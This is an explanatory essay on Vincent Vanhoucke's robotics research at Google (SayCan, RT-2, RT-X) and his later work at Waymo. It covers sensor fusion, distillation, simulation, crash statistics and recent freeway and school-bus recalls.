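The team tested 101 instructions on a one-armed robot on wheels, first in a replica of an office kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and then in the real kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and two had to agree for it to count as a success. The table shows five of the seven types of instruction.

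| Type of instruction | Number | Good plan, replica | Task done, replica | Good plan, real kitchen | Task done, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Plainly worded | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Depends on what the robot has already done | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Written by members of the public or kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
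| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

The robot planned about as well in the real kitchen as in the replica, but it completed 14 percentage points fewer tasks. The drop was largest for plainly worded requests such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", where the plans were just as good but completed tasks fell from 13 to seven. Each group of requests is small, so one task changes its completion rate by about seven points. Even so, this is the most useful evidence in these papers about how a laboratory result carries over to another place, and it is not very encouraging. A stranger's home would presumably be harder, because the replica copied the real kitchen's layout and the same team chose the objects and ran both tests.

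In Ahn and colleagues' results, adding the success estimates raised the share of good plans from 67% to 84%. This roughly halved the errors, though they claimed in their introduction that it nearly doubled performance. The benefit was largest where the right step depended on the robot's situation, and there the share of good plans rose from 18% to 64%.

Switching from an older language model, FLAN, to PaLM, Google's largest at the time, also raised the share of tasks the robot completed in the replica kitchen from 61% to 74%. This didn't require retraining the arm, so robots could now benefit directly from progress in language models. But the robot's physical abilities still limited it. When the team added drawer tasks, the system planned all 21 correctly but completed only a third of them.

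### RT-2: one model for words and movements

In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. By July Vanhoucke was "Distinguished Scientist and Head of Robotics" there. The merger did not immediately change the direction of the team's research. The next major model, RT-2, learned from robot recordings the team had made before the merger.

Vanhoucke (2023) introduced RT-2 to the public in *Speaking robot*. He wrote that earlier systems used separate parts for reasoning and movement, which played "an imperfect game of telephone". SayCan was one such system, since its language model had no influence over how the arm carried out a skill. RT-2 put both jobs into one network, which the team called a vision-language-action model, meaning a model trained on images and text that also outputs robot actions.

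*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started with models that could already answer questions about pictures. These models write their answers as sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and the team made them write movements in the same way. Eight numbers describe each action: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens and one for whether the task is finished. Each number except the last has 256 possible values. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres in either direction, for example, consecutive values would be about 0.8 millimetres apart.

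The robot sends the model a picture and an instruction, the model outputs eight numbers, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats. During training, the team mixed robot recordings with the original web data so that the model would keep its general knowledge while it learned to move. When the model controlled a robot, the team restricted its vocabulary to valid action tokens so that it could output only commands, not ordinary text.

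People made the recordings over 17 months by steering 13 robots through tasks such as opening drawers and picking up cans. They did so more than 130,000 times, according to a 2026 history of these models in the newsletter Understanding AI.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 matched its predecessor, RT-1, on familiar tasks and raised the success rate in unfamiliar situations from 32% to 62%. Both models learned from the same robot recordings, so additional robot data cannot explain the improvement. The effect of web knowledge is harder to separate from that of size, since RT-1 had 35 million weights and the largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion. Some individual trials are better evidence that web knowledge mattered. In one, a robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in any of the robot recordings. In another, a robot chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

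Vanhoucke wrote that RT-2 had an idea of how to throw away rubbish "even though it's never been trained to take that action". Brohan and colleagues reported more cautiously that the model could apply its physical skills in new ways, but that it had only the skills in the robot data. It could recognise a banana peel as rubbish from its web training, but to throw the peel away it had to use movements that people had demonstrated with other objects.

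RT-2 was also slow. The largest version ran in a data centre and produced one to three actions a second, while a version with 5 billion weights produced about five. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the ideal at around 50 actions a second. Karol Hausman, who worked on SayCan and RT-2, told the newsletter that the Taylor Swift trial was a moment of "huge, huge excitement", and later in the same interview called it a "pretty pathetic demonstration of what robots could do".

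RT-X followed a few months later. For this project, Google persuaded other laboratories to pool recordings from robots with different numbers of arms and joints. Models trained on the combined data generally performed better, so a robot could learn something from the practice of a differently built one. This is useful because robotics data is scarce, and it addresses a weakness of the earlier projects, which had relied on Google's own robots. In *What are VLAMs doing to Robotics?*, published by the International Federation of Robotics, the economist Simone Vannuccini argues that Google DeepMind used shared data and open software to attract outside researchers, and later incorporated the results into products it controlled.

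### Vanhoucke's part in the research

Vanhoucke's profile lists QT-Opt, SayCan and RT-X among the works for which he "won academic awards", but does not name the awards. All three were large team projects. He is tenth of eleven authors on QT-Opt. SayCan has 45 authors and RT-2 has 54, and both lists are alphabetical, like TensorFlow's.

SayCan's list of contributions names Vanhoucke once, among ten people who "managed or advised on the project". Hausman, Levine, Brian Ichter, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia designed or built the method, and others trained the skills, collected the data and wrote the paper. Chelsea Finn, another frequent collaborator, advised on the project, helped set its direction and wrote parts of the paper. Vanhoucke's role was therefore quite different from his role in 2011, when he was first author of the paper on running neural networks on ordinary processors.

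Vanhoucke's leadership still mattered, because someone had to keep the team together for years while it collected data that would be useful only later. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert called "the Google Brain robotics organization under Vincent Vanhoucke" his favourite example of consistently high-impact work. Author lists cannot show how much of that consistency was due to Vanhoucke. In USC Viterbi's *Trojan Trio Make Waves at Google DeepMind* (2023), Ryan Julian, one of RT-2's authors, said that "research is a team sport".

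### How language models changed the programme

Vanhoucke has publicly explained the change mostly in terms of data. A robot that learned everything first-hand would need billions of examples covering every object, room and task, which he considered impractical. A language model already had much of that knowledge from the web. The team's review of 2022, published by Google Research, described the aim as turning robot learning into "a scalable data problem". In a 2024 talk at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, Vanhoucke said the new models "bring problems of robotics into the semantic space", according to IFR. In other words, much of a robot's job becomes working out what things are and what people want, which language models are good at.

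According to USC Viterbi, The New York Times described RT-2 as "a quiet revolution". But Lambert argued that language models would help a robot understand objects and directions, not control its motors. He also thought that moving to a new environment was much harder for a robot than changing languages was for a chatbot. SayCan's results in the real kitchen support both points.

Since then, vision-language-action models have become a standard approach in robotics. Hausman left to start Physical Intelligence with four other members of the RT-2 team and two people from elsewhere. Levine was also a co-founder. Hausman told Understanding AI that the problem "can't be solved as priority number 20 in another organization". The company's models generate up to 50 actions at once instead of one at a time, which makes movements smoother, and they learn from their own attempts. By November 2025 its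 robots could make espresso, which takes much better control than pushing a can across a counter, so RT-2's clumsiness was not a permanent weakness of such models.

Carolina Parada, who had also helped manage and advise SayCan, was head of robotics at Google DeepMind by 2025. That year her team announced Gemini Robotics, based on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes robots preparing salads and folding an origami fox. The system returned to a two-part design. According to *Gemini Robotics*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two members of the team, one model in the cloud reasons about the task and updates the plan four times a second, and a smaller one handles the actions. Vanhoucke's objection to splitting reasoning from movement applies less here, because both parts come from the same large model and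 the action model also understands language. Physical Intelligence has kept planning and movement in a single model, so researchers still disagree about how far to combine them.

By 2026 general-purpose models could also operate robots directly, without special training for a particular machine. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola (2026), a computer scientist at MIT, compared this to a puppeteer working a puppet. A model such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra receives sensor readings over the internet and sends back commands. SayCan had needed a menu of trained skills because its language model could not control an arm. The newer models are starting to manage without such a menu, which weakens Lambert's argument that understanding language would not carry over to control. Isola still found robots controlled this way far less capable than those with dedicated software, and the delay between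 commands remains a problem, as it was for RT-2. He sees reach as the main advantage, because a robot already in use might need only a software update to connect to such a model.

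## The move to Waymo and self-driving cars

Vanhoucke moved to Waymo as a Distinguished Engineer in June 2024, according to the directory The Org. Neither The Org nor his Google profile describes his duties, and The Org lists no team for him. He gave one reason for the move in Unsupervised Learning's *Distinguished Engineer at Waymo Vincent Vanhoucke Unpacks the Breakthroughs and Bottlenecks* (2025), a podcast interview with the investment firm Redpoint. According to machine-written summaries of the interview on TubeGraph, an injury had led him to try Waymo's taxis, and he found the service "magical".

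Vanhoucke's name appears on a set of 2025 Waymo slides, *Foundation models for autonomous driving*. The slides present three research papers, all by other people, so they are evidence of how he explains the company's work rather than of what he has built there. Dragomir Anguelov, who worked on GoogLeNet with Vanhoucke, co-wrote two of the papers. Weights & Biases' *Drago Anguelov* introduces him as Waymo's head of research.

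### Two numbers and a street full of people

In November 2025, Vanhoucke discussed driving with host Hannah Fry on a podcast made by his former employer, Google DeepMind (*Waymo*, 2025). He said driving is in one sense the simplest problem in robotics, because a car needs only two numbers at any moment, one for steering and one for speeding up or slowing down. RT-2's arm needed eight, and some robots need hundreds.

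Choosing those two numbers is hard because they depend on the road, the law and what everyone nearby is about to do. Engineers can control who comes near a factory robot, but not who is in the street around a taxi. The car also has to recognise objects, because it can drive through a small heap of snow but not a rock of the same size, and a cat may change direction without warning.

### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

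Waymo's cars carry three main types of sensor. Cameras capture colour and signs but give less information about distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so it works in the dark, though polished metal can produce stray reflections. Radar measures the relative speed of other vehicles and can detect objects farther away, beyond the car in front.

Fry asked which sensor wins when they disagree. Vanhoucke replied that they don't vote, any more than a person's eyes vote on which side the nose is. The car combines the evidence and updates a belief, which is Bayes' rule again. If the sensors make their errors independently, the calculation for whether someone is standing in the road is:

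odds after = odds before × L_camera × L_lidar × L_radar

Each L is how many times more likely that sensor's reading would be if a person were there than if the road were empty. Suppose the odds that a person is there start at 1 to 99 on a dark street. The camera image shows almost nothing (L = 2), the lidar detects an upright shape (L = 30) and the radar detects slow movement (L = 10). The odds rise to 600 to 99, a probability of 86%. With the camera alone, the probability would be 2%.

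Vanhoucke said one can prove that adding information from different sources only improves the estimate. This is true if engineers know how each sensor fails. If heavy spray misleads the camera and the lidar in the same way, multiplying their evidence counts the same mistake twice. He therefore values sensors with different weaknesses.

Vanhoucke accepted that cameras alone could probably match human drivers, since people drive using their eyes. He argued for the other sensors because the public will expect a new technology to drive better than people do. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, went further in the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), calling multiple types of sensor "indispensable". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because it has already paid for the sensors and some of its rivals don't use lidar.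 Its crash figures don't show whether the extra sensors are needed, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers and not with the same cars using only cameras.

### Traffic as a conversation

Vanhoucke described traffic as a conversation made of movements. One car edges forward, another stops, and the first takes that as permission to go. His slides illustrate the idea with MotionLM, a Waymo model from 2023 that treats a path as a sentence and each short movement as a word. Like a language model, it predicts the next item from those before it:

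P(m₁, …, m_T | scene) = P(m₁ | scene) × P(m₂ | m₁, scene) × … × P(m_T | m₁, …, m_T₋₁, scene)

Here m_t stands for the movements of all road users at step t. Predicting them together matters when, for example, two drivers reach a junction at the same moment and each goes first half the time. Separate predictions would imply that both go in a quarter of cases, although in reality one nearly always waits. A joint model can learn that when one car moves, the other usually waits.

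Methods for training and enlarging language models carry over to driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied how driving models improve with size and data. Vanhoucke told Redpoint that the pattern resembles the one for language models, with different constants.

### Why small errors accumulate

The simplest way to train a driving model is to have it imitate recorded human drivers. The recordings show what good drivers do in the middle of the lane, but seldom how to recover from positions that a good driver would never get into. If the model drifts slightly, the next scene is less familiar, which makes another mistake more likely. Vanhoucke called this the "dagger problem", after DAgger, a training method designed to address it.

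Suppose a model chooses an action ten times a second and has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step. Over ten seconds, it will take 0.1 bad steps on average if it recovers from each one immediately. If it never recovers, every later step is bad too, and the average is about five. In that case, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the average number of bad steps. Real cars fall between these extremes.

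In closed-loop training, the model's actions in a simulator change what it sees next. The simulated traffic responds, and training corrects the model in situations that its own errors produced. QT-Opt's robots benefited similarly from practising with their latest policy. Waymo points out that replaying a recording is not enough because the recorded cars do not react to the model.

Engineers still start with imitation, then add reinforcement learning and human judgements about which behaviour is better. Vanhoucke said a Waymo car should generally behave like the most ordinary car on the road, because people take advantage of a timid car and an aggressive one disrupts traffic. But the car should not copy the common habit of driving too close to the car in front, and it should allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck.

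### A large teacher and a smaller driver

A car's computer has to respond in a fraction of a second, with limited memory and without relying on an internet connection. Vanhoucke had faced similar constraints with speech recognisers. He told both podcasts that Waymo uses distillation, in which a very large "teacher" model in a data centre trains the smaller models that run in the car. The teacher can be slow because the car does not use it while driving.

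In the usual form of distillation, the small model learns to match the teacher's probabilities by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

The teacher assigns option i probability qᵢ, and the small model assigns it pᵢ. Suppose a recording shows a driver slowing down to pass an ambulance. The recording contains only that action, but the teacher might assign 60% to slowing down, 35% to stopping and 5% to carrying on at speed. The small model then also learns that stopping would have been reasonable and carrying on at speed would not.

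The teacher model learns from driving data and from the web, which helps with things Waymo's cars have rarely encountered. Vanhoucke's examples were crash scenes and the emergency vehicles of Tokyo or London. However, a small model can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

A separate layer therefore checks each proposed plan against explicit rules, such as not hitting anything and not running a red light. Vanhoucke argued that engineers can enforce such rules only if part of the system describes the road in concrete terms. This is his objection to a purely "end-to-end" network, which turns sensor readings straight into driving commands. Waymo also does research on that approach, and his slides include EMMA, a model based on Gemini that produces a path for the car from images and text.

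### What simulation can show

Vanhoucke said Waymo had driven billions of miles in simulation, far more than on roads. Its engineers can replay an incident as if the other driver were drunk, change the season from spring to winter, or simulate a pile-up they hope never happens on the road. They can also test old and new software in exactly the same situation, which is impossible in road tests.

A simple formula shows where this evidence runs out:

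crashes per mile = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile, and pᵢ is the chance that the car crashes in it. A good simulator can estimate pᵢ, but fᵢ can only come from experience on real roads, and a situation nobody has thought of is missing from the sum. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which may not appear in a sample of a million tickets. Road driving also tests whether simulated people behave like real ones.

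Vanhoucke told Redpoint that better "world models", which generate realistic scenes that respond to a driver's actions, could transform the field. He thought the main obstacle was causality. A model can learn from video what usually happens next without learning what would happen if the car braked.

### The crash record

On Google DeepMind's podcast, Vanhoucke said Waymo's rate of crashes with severe injuries was about 88% lower than that of human drivers, and called the cars around ten times safer. An 88% reduction is closer to eight times, but the figures have since improved. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page.

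| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine, would be a reduction of about 85%. Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison, since the national average is just over one per 100 million miles.

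Waymo's researchers calculated the human baseline by dividing police-reported crashes by miles driven in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's taxis drive most. The weighting matters because the baseline for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The researchers also assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They made no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

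Other choices favour Waymo. The baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving contributed. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). But Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the calculations, and its methods have passed peer review. The evidence for fewer injuries on city streets is strong, but it does not cover freeways, which the human baseline excludes.

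### Freeways, school buses and hand signals

Vanhoucke told Redpoint in February 2025 that Waymo had largely dealt with problems such as highway driving. He was more careful that November, when he pointed out that it is not safe for a car in trouble on a freeway to just stop. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways the same month.

Waymo's freeway service has since shut down twice, as Nusca (2026) recounts in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according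 to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides elsewhere.

School buses pose a similar problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in the online registry The Machine Record. Waymo presumably tested both corrections in simulation, so the repeated failures are good evidence that such tests can miss problems that occur on the road.

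Vanhoucke told Fry about watching a construction worker stop a Waymo with a raised hand, and said the company had to live up to that trust. A year later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals and once because they could enter closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

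These failures can occur alongside a low injury rate, because a car can break an important rule many times before anyone gets hurt. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect the technology to work perfectly but shouldn't. He wants companies to be more open about its limits and about the remote staff who help cars in difficulty.

### Does self-driving need another breakthrough?

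Vanhoucke told Fry that he believes the current generation of technology is the right one, though he did not claim that Waymo had solved self-driving. He also knows that early success can be misleading. In 1995 a car crossed the United States with about 98% of the driving automated, but commercial service took another 30 years.

Waymo's half a million rides a week support Vanhoucke's view, at least for city streets. Igal Raichelgauz, founder of the driving-software company Autobrains, disagrees with him about what remains to be solved. In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, he credits Waymo with making the technology commercial but argues that its cars still fail in ways no human would. Failures around construction zones and police officers are fair examples, but they do not prove that current methods have reached their limit, since more data and larger models may fix them.

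Vanhoucke told Redpoint that the main challenge was now the "long tail" of rare situations, which a large fleet encounters every week, and that simulation was an important way to prepare for them. But he thought good world models might require a new architecture, according to TubeGraph. If so, Waymo could keep expanding with today's technology but still need a new idea to handle the rarest cases.
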